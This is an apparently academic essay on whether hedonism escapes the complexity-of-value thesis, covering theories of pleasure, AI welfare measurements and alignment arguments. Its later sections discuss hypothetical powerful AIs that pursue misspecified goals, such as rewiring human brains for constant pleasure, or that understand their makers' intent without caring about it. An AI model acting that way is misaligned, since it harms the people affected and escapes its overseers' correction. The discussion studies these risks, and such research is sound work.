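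How the hedonist defends his view determines how much trouble the other goods cause him. He can be strict about evidence, as Sinhababu is, and reject Ross's convictions as products of unreliable processes. His theory of value then rests entirely on introspection, and it has no support if introspection reveals only that pleasure feels good. Or he can be lenient, as Tännsjö is. Tännsjö takes moral realism for granted, thinks there are no conclusive arguments for or against hedonistic utilitarianism, and defends it as the best explanation of the moral judgements that survive critical examination. This method doesn't threaten the claim that pain is bad, but it admits Ross's judgements as evidence, and hedonism fits many of them badly. Tännsjö accepts, for example, that it could be right to torture one person to raise the well-being of many very happy people by an amount too small for them to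 notice.

A hedonistic utilitarian can also accept the metaethical claim and argue that pleasure is the only thing people would still want for its own sake after full reflection. According to Silverstein, Brandt held a view of this kind about well-being. Brandt defined a person's good as whatever she would desire if fully and vividly informed, and argued that only happiness meets this definition. On his view, happiness is valuable because we desire it. Street's dilemma doesn't undermine this position, since there are no independent facts that our judgements could get right or wrong, and we need introspection only to learn what we like.

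The drawback is that hedonism becomes a prediction about what people would want, and there is little evidence for that prediction. Silverstein's account of how happiness shapes desires doesn't help. Like the woman who took up mathematics to impress her father, the student may learn where her love of philosophy came from and keep it. If things are good because our desires for them survive reflection, the origin of her desire doesn't make philosophy any less good.

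Hedonistic *utilitarianism* needs a second prediction, that people would come to care about everyone's pleasure equally. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject the idea that parents owe no more to their own children than to strangers. He may be wrong about what they would think after ideal reflection, but the burden of proof is on the hedonist, who needs nearly all of them to change their minds.

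Some people will probably still reject hedonism after full reflection. Yudkowsky may be one of them, since he refused the pill for the joy of scientific discovery in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Suppose he hears every argument, imagines life on the pill as vividly as anyone can, and still refuses. The hedonist may say that Yudkowsky's reflection is incomplete, but then the hedonist has to identify a mistake, such as a false belief or a failure of imagination. If the only sign of a mistake is that Yudkowsky still values discovery, the hedonist is defining "full reflection" as reflection that ends in hedonism, and the argument is circular.

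If there is no such mistake, the hedonist has to accept that discovery is good for Yudkowsky, or else tie the word "good" to the attitudes of people like himself. But Yudkowsky can do the same with his own attitudes, and then, as with the drugged villagers, neither has shown that the other is wrong. An appeal to what most people would value might settle the matter, but it would count against the hedonist if most people kept some final desires for things other than pleasure.

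The two positions would differ if, say, 100 people had reflected fully, and 40 of them cared only about pleasure while 60 still cared about real friends and real discoveries too. Someone offers all of them a permanent and very pleasant illusion, which nobody would regret and which would affect no one else. A hedonist who denies the metaethical claim can tell all 100 that they would lose nothing of value by taking the offer. A hedonist who accepts the claim can say this only to the 40. He may still want the other 60 to take the offer, because he cares only about pleasure, but he has no ground for calling their refusal a mistake.

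## How much it takes to specify pleasure exactly

Hedonists recognize only one good, but that good can still take a long description. An exact description of hedonism would have to explain how to identify pleasure in any brain or machine, measure it, and combine the amounts, in terms that a reader who had never felt pleasure could follow. The description's length would depend partly on what pleasure is, and philosophers have two main theories.

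### Pleasure as a feeling and pleasure as something liked

On the feeling theory, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. The English philosopher John Locke thought that this feeling is so basic that nobody can describe it, and that people know it only by having it. On the attitude theory, an experience is a pleasure because the person having it likes it or wants it for its own sake. Brax (2009), in *Hedonism as the Explanation of Value*, calls the attitude theory the majority view among philosophers who have written at length about pleasure since Sidgwick.

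The attitude theory is popular because pleasures vary so much. Listening to a Mozart opera feels nothing like getting into a hot bath on a cold day, and it doesn't feel much like listening to John Coltrane either. If pleasures have no feeling in common, something else must make them all pleasures, and the obvious candidate is that people like them.

Defenders of the attitude theory have had to add conditions to it. The person must want the experience for itself, because a patient may want to feel drowsy only as a sign that an anaesthetic is working. The person must also want the experience while having it. Heathwood gives the example of a man who longs for a breakfast cereal he loved as a child and finds it far too sweet when he tastes it again.

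Defenders of the feeling theory can reply that red and green are both colours even though they look very different. Pleasantness may be a similarly general quality, or a scale on which experiences of every kind can be placed. Brax himself combines the theories by making the liking part of the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses the possibility that there are several basic kinds of pleasure. In that case, a programmer might need a separate criterion for each, and the description of hedonism would begin to resemble Frankena's list.

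Even if pleasure is one simple feeling, hedonism may not have a short description. "Simple" here means that the feeling has no parts to describe, and a program that detects it could still be long. Hedonism would take one line in an invented programming language with a built-in command that returned the amount of pleasure in any physical system. But to run that line on a real computer, one would need a translator into ordinary instructions, and the translator would have to contain the whole definition of pleasure.

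The attitude theory doesn't avoid the problem, because a program would still have to recognise experiences and tell which ones are liked by whoever has them. If liking is a disposition to prolong an experience, the definition might be short, since behaviour would reveal liking. But the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that cannot act but still care how the weather turns out. They could presumably enjoy sunshine without being disposed to prolong it. If liking is instead a feeling, the program would still have to detect a feeling.

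### Five open questions

In a comment on Dai's 2011 post about simple values, one of his critics pointed out that even utilitarian theories, supposedly among the simplest, leave many questions open. Changing the answer to one of them can change a theory's verdicts dramatically. For a hedonist, the main questions are:

1. Which physical systems feel pleasure? The critic asked how the value of a complex AI would diminish if someone gradually removed its memory, intelligence and abilities.
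2. Does a larger number in a program's memory mean more pleasure?
3. Do two exact copies of a happy mind contain twice as much pleasure as one?
4. Should we maximise the total amount of pleasure or the average?
5. How should we compare worlds that contain infinitely many people?

The question about numbers arises because many programs learn from rewards, which are just numbers that the programmer assigns to outcomes. In a method called Q-learning, the program estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to. In the simplest case, the correct estimates satisfy

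Q(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, *s*′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the programmer multiplies every reward by 10, every correct Q becomes ten times as large. The actions keep the same order, so the trained program behaves exactly as before. Adding 5 to every reward in a task that never ends raises every Q by 5/(1 − γ), or 50 if γ is 0.9, and again changes no choice, although rewards that were all negative may now be positive.

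A hedonist who equated pleasure with the number would have to say that the programmer made the program happier by changing the units. If he looked only at behaviour instead, he would have no unit for comparing the program's pleasure with a person's, and no zero point for telling its pleasure from its pain.

The questions about copies and averages interact. Suppose one can create either world A, where 100 different people have 5 units of pleasure each, or world B, where 200 computers run exactly the same mind and each run has 4 units of pleasure.

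| | Count every copy | Count identical copies once |
|---|---|---|
| **Total pleasure** | A 500, B 800: B is better | A 500, B 4: A is better |
| **Average pleasure** | A 5, B 4: A is better | A 5, B 4: A is better |

Even the number of copies may be unclear. If an engineer splits a computer with very thick wires lengthwise into two working computers, it is hard to say when one mind becomes two.

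Adding up pleasure is harder still in infinite worlds, because the total can depend on the order in which we count people, and hedonism doesn't specify an order. Suppose infinitely many people have a pleasure of +1 and infinitely many have −1. If we list them alternately, the running total never rises above 1. If we list two happy people for each unhappy one, it grows without limit, although every person still appears exactly once.

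### Thirty-two versions of hedonism

If philosophers narrowed each of the five questions to two answers, there would be 2⁵ = 32 versions of hedonism, and choosing one would take 5 bits. With a thousand candidate answers to each question, there would be 10¹⁵ versions, but choosing one would take only about 50 bits, roughly what it takes to store six letters of text.

These bits only select from answers already written out, so the lengths of the answers count too. The choice between total and average adds very little, because the average is just the total divided by the number of people. A rule for copies or for infinite worlds might take a page. But nobody has written a criterion for which physical systems feel pleasure and how much, so nobody knows how long it would be.

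The critic worried more about getting the answers right than about length. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five independent answers has only a 33% chance of being right about all of them. Dai asked whether a person with no intuitions about some of the questions might reasonably count as indifferent rather than uncertain, in which case any answer would do. That is plausible for split computers but not for the choice between total and average, since most people who understand that question have some opinion on it.

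The critic also complained that in sixty years utilitarians had not produced a formal criterion for identifying pleasure and pain. Pointing to existing people and animals isn't enough, because two criteria that match on all of them could still differ on which new arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure. Dai replied that utilitarians had little reason to look for such a criterion until recently, and that science might help them find one.

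### The dialogue about worthwhile happiness

Arbital's dialogue about "worthwhile happiness" shows how much of the programmer's explanation a hedonist can leave out. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny Q-learning programs with high rewards. The natural objection is that such programs feel nothing. A hedonist can raise this objection too, but needs a physical criterion for pleasure to justify it.

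The AI next proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. The hedonist should stop objecting if the person enjoys the stimulation. Berridge's research on rats suggests that the person might not enjoy it, even if it makes them want more. If they do, the brain contains what the hedonist thinks is good, and his only remaining question is whether some other arrangement would contain more.

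An ordinary hedonist doesn't have to explain, as the programmer later does, why a perfect simulation isn't enough. Feldman has proposed a theory on which pleasure taken in something false is worth less, so he would also object to the simulation. But even he would only have to define a true belief, not a good relationship.

Arbital compares writing an exact rule for worthwhile happiness to writing a rule by hand to recognise pictures of cats, which it treats as impossible. Recognising pleasure might be just as hard. If the whole description takes 1,000 bytes and excluding the Q-learning programs takes 900 of them, the hedonist saves only 10% of the work by stopping at the wired brain. If the exclusion takes 50 bytes, he saves 95%. The dialogue mentions the exclusion only briefly, so it gives no reason to prefer either figure.

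### Dai's reply

Dai replied that if the list of open questions shows anything about complexity, it shows that all values are complex. It would not follow that human values are much more complex than those of an agent that wants only to maximise pleasure, which Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument is supposed to establish. The critic accepted this description, and was more confident that all values are complex than that the evolutionary argument is sound.

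Dai is right, and the mathematics of description length supports him. Like a hedonist, a pluralist who thinks pleasure is one of several goods needs a criterion for pleasure and has to decide about copies, averages and infinite worlds. A short program could delete the other goods from an exact description of this pluralist's values, leaving a description of hedonism. Since a short program's output can't be much more complex than its input, hedonism can't be much more complex than a pluralism that contains it.

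Hedonism could be only slightly simpler than pluralism, however. Suppose the criterion for pleasure takes a million bits because it has to specify what a mind is. If definitions of knowledge and friendship can reuse most of that and add 50,000 bits, pluralism is 5% longer than hedonism. If pleasure instead takes 1,000 bits and the other goods take a million, pluralism is about a thousand times as long.

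The critic also argued that wanting variety, or the safety of loved ones, seems hardly more arbitrary than a hedonism precise enough to answer all the questions. So someone who gives up his love of variety because he can find no reason for it should also worry about his answer to the question about copies. This is a good reply to Dai's demand that every value have a reason, but it is no reason to prefer pluralism, because pluralists have to answer that question too.

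### Measuring pleasantness in brains

Neuroscientists have made some progress towards a physical criterion, at least for humans. In a typical study, people lie in a scanner that records their brain activity while they see, taste or feel something and rate it. A computer then searches for a pattern of weights, one for each small volume of the brain, that predicts the ratings. *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses*, a study of hot sauce, applied an established pain pattern to new scans by multiplying the activity in each volume by its weight and adding up the results, which gives one number per scan.

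Researchers have tested such patterns more thoroughly for unpleasantness than for pleasure. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (*A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, 2015) found a pattern of brain activity in 121 people that tracked how bad disturbing pictures made them feel. In 61 other people, the pattern separated strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5% accuracy. But it did not respond to physical pain, so it cannot be a general measure of unpleasantness.

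In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022) exposed people to pressure pain, heat pain, nasty sounds and nasty pictures, each at four intensities. They found a pattern of brain activity common to all four types, along with patterns specific to each. This is some evidence against the view that unpleasant experiences have nothing in common, but it doesn't decide between the theories of pleasure and pain, because the common pattern might reflect a shared feeling or a shared wish for the experience to stop.

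Pleasure and pain may also share a scale. *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, a 2024 study of 58 people by Lee, Lee and colleagues, examined how the brain represents the pleasantness and intensity of both. Soo Ahn Lee told Medical Xpress (2024) that pain and pleasure share the same underlying information about pleasantness, and that several brain regions represent it. When Brax wrote in 2009, it seemed that one region behind the eyes, the orbitofrontal cortex, might be roughly where pleasure happens. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* reports that activity in that region and three others predicted how pleasant people found smells. In two of the four, the predictions were better for bad smells than for good ones.

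A hedonist could adopt one of these patterns as his criterion, and its length would be easy to bound. A pattern with 200,000 weights of 10 bits each takes 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes, before any compression. But the pattern describes how pleasantness appears in a scan of a human brain, so it can't be applied to an octopus, whose brain has a different layout, or to a computer.

### Measuring pleasure in machines

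Whether a machine can feel pleasure depends on which theory of pleasure is correct. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. They suspect that these agents lack the internal structure that a distinctive feeling of pleasure would require. The attitude theory leaves the question more open, since a machine might have something like a liking without that structure.

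Several research groups have looked for "functional" pleasure, an internal state that has the same causes and effects as pleasure, whether or not anyone feels it. The best-known attempt is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). The researchers gave language models pairs of conversations, presented as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. They then fitted a scale to the answers, on which creative work scored 1.32 and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored −1.63. They also report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones, which a hedonist would need and which rewards in Q-learning don't supply.

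*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews this study and two others. The Center's researchers tested 56 models and found that larger ones gave more consistent answers. They also asked models to rate each conversation from 1 to 7, and these ratings correlated only moderately with the comparisons (0.47 on average across 42 models). Models that could end a conversation tended to do so more often when it had a low score, though this tendency was much stronger in some than in others.

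Williams accepts that the three studies found internal states that can be positive or negative, vary in strength and respond predictably to events, but he argues that this falls well short of pleasure. A model might end certain conversations and report sadness about them because it has learned that its makers consider the topics inappropriate. The Center's researchers did not alter the internal state directly to see whether the model would then end a conversation. None of the three groups tested whether a model would act to change its own state, the way a person with a headache takes a painkiller.

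Specifying pleasure also requires specifying who feels it, and here the evidence is less favourable. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic identified internal representations of 171 emotions in one of the company's models. The main dimension along which these varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. But the model used the same representations for its own supposed emotions, the user's and those of characters in a story. One would expect this of a system that understands joy, whether or not it ever feels any.

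Evidence about choice is a little stronger. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in one model's internal activity that they could strengthen to make the model choose a task it would otherwise avoid, though the same method failed on a larger model. Even if the method had fully succeeded, it would be evidence of wanting, which Berridge distinguished from liking. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that AI systems already have welfare-like states in the functional sense, and proposes three tests for when it is reasonable to attribute such a state to a system.

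The Center for AI Safety also searched for inputs that would maximize its scores, and some of these are images that look like noise to people. If the score measured pleasure, a hedonist would have to think it very good to show these images to billions of copies of a model. The Center does not claim that today's models are conscious, and the score cannot establish whether they are, since it comes from the models' own answers. Neuroscientists can check a brain pattern against the reports of people, who nearly everyone agrees feel pleasure. Nobody has a comparable check for a language model or for the tiny programs in Arbital's dialogue.

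## Which claim each argument about AI alignment needs

Writers on AI alignment use the complexity of value thesis in three arguments. They advise programmers against writing a fixed goal into a powerful AI by hand, warn that a future steered by slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless, and predict that an AI which behaves well in familiar situations may behave badly in new ones. A hedonist who rejects the normative claim can escape only part of the third argument.

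### The orthogonality thesis

All three arguments assume that a very intelligent machine would not find the right values by itself. This assumption is usually supported by the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By "intelligence" he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore be far better than any human at running companies and designing factories and still want nothing except more paperclips. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a machine that wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

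One might object to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that an intelligent enough machine would work out what is good and then want it. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, the machine could know all about goodness and go on making paperclips. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Knowing what is good might move the machine a little, while a stronger desire for paperclips outweighs it. Or the machine might plan superbly but be unable to recognise moral facts.

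The thesis is therefore compatible with moral realism, and it needs none of the three claims about value. Hedonists have as much reason to accept it as anyone. Sinhababu thinks that introspection shows pleasure to be good. But a machine that feels no pleasure can't learn this by introspection, and one that does could still want paperclips more than pleasure.

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that intelligence and goals are fully independent. He uses Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. In Sharon Street's version, a woman with this attitude books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that she will panic and cancel on the day, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that some strange goals make an agent worse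 at reaching its ends. A machine that wants paperclips faces no such conflict, however, because it wants the same thing every day. Petersen also grants that a perfectly coherent mind devoted to causing suffering seems possible, and his argument that a superintelligence would be ethical relies on further assumptions about what any superintelligence would believe.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that a nice AI would be hard to build. Arbital points out that if wanting the right things were scarcely more complicated than wanting diamonds, a nice AI might not be especially hard to build, even though nasty ones were possible. The complexity of value thesis is supposed to show that building a nice one would be hard.

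### Writing a goal by hand

The argument against fixed, handwritten goals goes roughly as follows:

1. A powerful AI would pursue the goal its programmers wrote, even where the wording departs from what they meant.
2. Once it was powerful enough, they could no longer correct the goal.
3. Nobody can yet write down exactly what we want in terms that a computer can use.
4. So programmers should not write a fixed goal into a powerful AI by hand.

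The third premise is much weaker than the complexity of value thesis, though the two look alike. It is about what anyone can write today, and it would be true even if people wanted only one thing. Petersen shows this with the paperclip machine. Its programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, paperclips that are 20 nanometres long or snap at a touch, and paperclips in a computer simulation. They would also have to decide whether something is a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. A machine that counted only usable paperclips would be much less dangerous.

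A commenter on Arbital made the same point about diamonds. Even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, the commenter wrote, we would still be far from ready to commit irrevocably to one specification of that goal. Chemists can define diamond in a line, but the AI would also need a rule for identifying carbon atoms in whatever model of the world it formed, and a rule for cases the chemists had not considered.

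Hedonists are in the same position. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) considers what a very powerful machine would do with different definitions of "pleasure". One definition is the "pleasure gloss" that some neuroscientists think certain small regions of the brain add to sensations. A machine that maximised this gloss in people might rebuild their brains so that they felt it constantly while lying still on the ground. If programmers instead defined pleasure as any reward signal, the machine might produce something like the universe of tiny programs in Arbital's dialogue.

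Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from people's dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. This dislike is evidence for the descriptive claim, which a hedonist can accept. He can also accept what happens to the people on the ground if they really are in bliss, though he will regret that the definition covers only humans. But the tiny programs may feel nothing at all, so he has the same reason as a pluralist to avoid writing the goal by hand.

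The commenter on Arbital then asked whether the complexity of our values matters in practice, once we admit that we can't specify them. A reply suggested that it does if we want an AI for limited tasks. Suppose someone asks an AI to paint all the cars pink. If a simple test could separate sensible ways of doing this from catastrophic ones, such as filling galaxies with pink cars, people could build a useful assistant and leave the question of what is good for later. If even this test is complicated, that plan won't work. But the difficulty then lies in describing what people mean by an ordinary request, which depends on what they want rather than on what is good.

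AI companies mostly no longer need the advice, because they train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on people's ratings of the models' answers. The researcher Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts the argument but thinks complexity of value "pretty much just tells us that we need an AI to learn human values". He later added that the first premise fits current models badly. People who worried about AI around 2015 often imagined a machine that took its instructions too literally, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

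Learning does not remove the problem of specification, because someone still has to choose what the AI learns from and what counts as getting it right. Petersen describes the difficulty as a dilemma. If the AI changes its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal, and if there is no standard, the change is arbitrary. For a language model, the standard is roughly what people wrote and what the raters approved of. That may be good enough for answering questions, but it is less clearly good enough for a machine with great power over the future.

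### The missing fifty bytes

The warning about slightly wrong values depends on the fragility of value. The argument is:

1. Very powerful agents will shape the future to fit their values as closely as they can.
2. If an agent's values are even slightly wrong, the future that fits them best will be nearly worthless.
3. Without great care, the values of the most powerful agents will be at least slightly wrong.
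4. So without great care, the future will be nearly worthless.

Arbital supports the second premise with the example of an AI that lacks 50 of the 1,000 bytes and produces no value, because the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious. But if the missing bytes had contained the exact rate at which people should trade music for sport, the AI might have produced 99% of the value. Carlsmith reports that the researcher Katja Grace made the same criticism of *Value is Fragile*, pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather special ways for values to be slightly different. Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one loss would be fatal on its own, not that every loss would be.

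The result depends on how the parts of value combine. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses a simple model in which five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each take a random value between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0 on the fifth is worth 0. If the value were the average instead, the same future would be worth 0.8. The table compares the two rules over all the futures in the model.

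| | Value is the product | Value is the average |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean value of a future** | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| **Value that only 1 future in 1,000 exceeds** | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| **Share of futures at least half as good as that** | about 1.5% | about 69% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to take the product rule seriously, though they do not claim it is correct. Someone with good health, close friends, plenty of money and severe depression may have a life much closer to average than to excellent. This example is persuasive, but an average seems to fit other cases better. Someone who has never cared for art may have a life almost as good as that of a similar person who loves it.

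The normative claim that there are many goods is neither sufficient nor necessary for value to be fragile. On a pluralist view in which eighteen goods add up and contribute equally, an AI that leaves one out and provides the rest in full loses about 6% of the value. A hedonistic utilitarian recognizes only one good, pleasure, but the total is roughly the number of minds multiplied by how long each lives and how much pleasure it feels in a typical moment. If an AI fills a billion galaxies with minds that feel nothing, that total is zero.

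### Values that differ slightly after reflection

Carlsmith discusses a more general argument for fragility, which does not depend on any particular list of goods. Suppose that, among ordinary options, whatever scores well on one standard also scores well on another. A powerful agent searches a far larger set of options, and its favourite may be one where the two standards are unrelated. A hospital that wants fewer patients to report pain will at first buy better drugs and hire more nurses, which also makes the patients better off. If it pursues the target without limit, it will turn away anyone in pain. People who write about AI call this *extremal Goodhart*, after a law named for the economist Charles Goodhart, according to which a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

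This explains how the fragility claim could be true, but not how often it is. Carlsmith says defenders of the fragility claim need to explain much more fully when and why the agreement breaks down. It may break down badly between paperclips and happiness but only slightly between two theories of fairness.

Carlsmith also asks what the argument implies about human beings, since nothing in it is specific to machines. If two people's values still differed slightly after full reflection, a future shaped entirely by one of them could be nearly worthless to the other. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with people living on experience machines, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of futures that have lost their value. If the friends would still hold these views after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's values a future shaped by them would be roughly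 as worthless as one shaped by a paperclip machine.

Hedonists could end up in the same position towards one another. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who, on reflection, disagree about exactly which experience is best. One group wants to fill the universe with "hedonium-1" and another with "hedonium-2". If value is as fragile as Arbital suggests, each group should regard the other's future as close to worthless. A person who took this seriously could trust nobody else with the future, and eventually not even his own future self, since something like reading a book might change his mind.

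Carlsmith does not hold this view, and he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they had the power. Defenders of fragility agree about most people, so they need to explain why small differences among humans are harmless. They can say that humans would come to agree after reflection, but nobody has shown this, and Dai's doubts about where reflection leads count against it. Or they can say that small differences usually do little harm, but then some slightly wrong AIs would do little harm as well. The argument works best when the AI's values are very different from ours, rather than slightly different.

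### How much of the best future different views expect

Carlsmith's case concerns one person's future as judged by another. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the value of the best possible future a typical good-looking future would have. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between that best future and extinction. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

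Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. How close this comes to the best future depends on the moral view:

- On views where value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, it is worth almost nothing. Total hedonistic utilitarianism is one such view. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve about one part in 20 billion.
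- Some views put an upper limit on the value of the whole universe. If the universe is vast and contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value again grows almost in proportion to resources.
- Other views put a limit on the value that humanity itself can add. If they count good and bad things separately, a single star system's worth of bad things is enough to spoil a future that fills all the galaxies within reach.
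- If they instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the common-sense utopia may be worth 0.8 or so. But then a million galaxies of happiness, a million equally strong galaxies of misery and one small utopia would also count as mostly great.

Only the last of these views is easy to satisfy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. They conclude that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures. People may still reach that range by aiming for it, or get part of the way there by striking bargains. According to Forethought's companion essay, MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%.

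Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument supports the warning about slightly wrong values in one sense only. It shows how easily a future can fall short of the best, which is much easier to establish than that the future would contain nothing good. A future worth 0.0001 on their scale is a small fraction of something enormous, so it can still contain a hundred billion happy people at any moment. Few people would call that future worthless. Yudkowsky's examples, such as a universe without consciousness, are worthless in the ordinary sense.

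Their scale does not reassure the hedonist, however. Many people who reject total hedonistic utilitarianism would be delighted with the common-sense utopia, but a total hedonistic utilitarian has to regard it as achieving a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

### A standard of worth without a metaethics

Calling a future worthless requires some standard of worth. Ross, Lewis and Sinhababu could each supply one, though they would disagree completely about what makes it correct. The argument doesn't need the metaethical claim, because it works with any of their standards as long as small errors are serious by that standard.

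Metaethics can still affect how likely the third premise is. Yudkowsky thinks that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects a mind whose goals are slightly wrong. A moral realist might reply that moral facts could correct it, but this would work only if an AI found those facts and cared about them. A realist who accepts the orthogonality thesis has no reason to count on that, and so can share Yudkowsky's worry while rejecting his metaethics.

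In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that what an AI wants after training will be strange and almost impossible to predict, much as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would invent ice cream and contraception. Robin Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, that the argument proves too much, because it implies we should fear our descendants as much as we fear AI. He argues that they will also change through selection and training, including the training that every culture gives its young, so by the same reasoning nobody can predict what they will want, and they will be far more powerful than we are.

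Some people replied to Hanson that AI will change faster, or that human desires are less easily moulded. He answered that human culture changes values quickly too, and that what matters is how much happens to the creatures involved, not how many years pass. He also doubted that happy minds are rare, that training tells us nothing about what a mind will want later, and that people can influence AI only at the start.

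A commenter defended Yudkowsky and Soares by comparing values to car engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to a working engine would break it, but competent engineers can improve it. In the same way, good things last if creatures who care about them deliberately make others who care about them too.

This is a good reply to the charge that the argument condemns all change. But much cultural change happens without anyone designing it, so whoever gives this reply also concedes part of Hanson's point, that our descendants may drift away from our values without any help from AI. The remaining disagreement is about how far the two kinds of change would go. Human descendants would presumably keep human brains for some time, and with them the capacity for pleasure, which an AI need not have. A hedonist has most to gain if Hanson is right that happy minds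 are common, because hedonists do not mind how strange those minds are in other ways.

### Good conduct in familiar cases

The last argument compares learning what is good with learning about facts. Arbital gives it in roughly these steps:

1. People can test an AI only on a limited range of cases, and a powerful AI will face very different ones.
2. It will act well in those cases only if it has learned something general that settles them too.
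3. Reasoning about facts has a simple core, so a mind that learns it on some problems can apply it to others.
4. Value has no such core and consists of many independent parts.
5. So an AI that acts well in familiar cases may act badly in unfamiliar ones.

Human history illustrates the third step. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could find fruit trees, avoid snakes and notice who was plotting against them. It did not select for understanding the motion of the planets, but the same abilities were enough for people to work that out. Arbital predicts that AI will generalise in the same way about facts but not about ethics.

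A hedonist can object to the fourth step. If only pleasure is good, value does have a core. An AI that has learned to comfort a crying child, relieve a toothache and keep a lonely man company could apply one rule, more pleasure and less pain, to a world of digital minds that nobody mentioned in its training. A pluralist about goods has no such rule. An AI that has learned the value of friendship, knowledge and pleasure could infer little from it about how much variety a civilisation of copied minds should have.

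The hedonist's objection works only if his core is simple enough to learn, which depends on the unanswered question of what counts as pleasure in a brain or a computer. A monist whose single good had a very long description would have to accept the fourth step, because that step is about description length, and pluralism is only one reason to believe it.

A more serious problem is that an AI might not learn the core of human values even if that core is simple. In the three familiar cases, the rules "more pleasure", "make people say that they feel better" and "make people stop complaining" all lead to the same actions. They lead to different actions only in unfamiliar cases, such as a drug that leaves people miserable and unable to complain. An AI could therefore learn the wrong rule from the familiar cases.

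Arbital raises a related difficulty about learning values from examples. The examples may never include a case in which a particular part of the 1,000 bytes makes a difference, and then the AI can't learn that part from them. This applies to hedonism as much as to any other theory.

The argument can also be about conduct that people would approve of after thinking it over, rather than conduct that is good. This version needs the descriptive claim, because if people want many different things, their approval in new cases will depend on many different things. A hedonist who accepts the descriptive claim, as Sidgwick did, has to accept this version and can reply only that what people approve of is sometimes not worth having.

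An AI trained on people's ratings learns from people who want friends, knowledge and freedom for their own sake. If the training succeeds completely, the AI will value these things in the same way. Hedonists think only pleasure is valuable for its own sake, so they would say the AI has learned its raters' mistake.

### What language models have learned

Since 2023, language models have made the argument from familiar cases harder to defend. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, in written answers that anyone can check. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as an adequate "human value function". That would largely solve the problem of stating what we want, though he granted that it would not make any machine care about the answer.

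Barnett's critics said that he had misread the history, and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values. The hard part, they said, was always to make it care. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't throw away their contraceptives, and an AI could likewise understand exactly what its makers intended without caring about it. Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had always expected this difficulty, but he quoted passages in which they also treated specifying human values as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first fault Soares found was that the broom's goal left out most of what Mickey cared about.

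Barnett seems right that people once thought specification was harder than it now looks. Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early. Whether this makes the larger problem easier depends on what people want the value function for.

Barnett asks only that the function be as good as an average person's judgement. That may be enough to stop an AI from burning down a building to get someone out of it. But if a powerful machine searched for whatever future the model rated highest, the search would reach outcomes unlike any that people have written about, and some of the highest ratings could be mistakes. The model's answers also mostly reflect what people say now, which may differ from what they would want after reflection. So the warning about slightly wrong values applies to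 Barnett's function if a machine maximises it, but much less if people only consult it.

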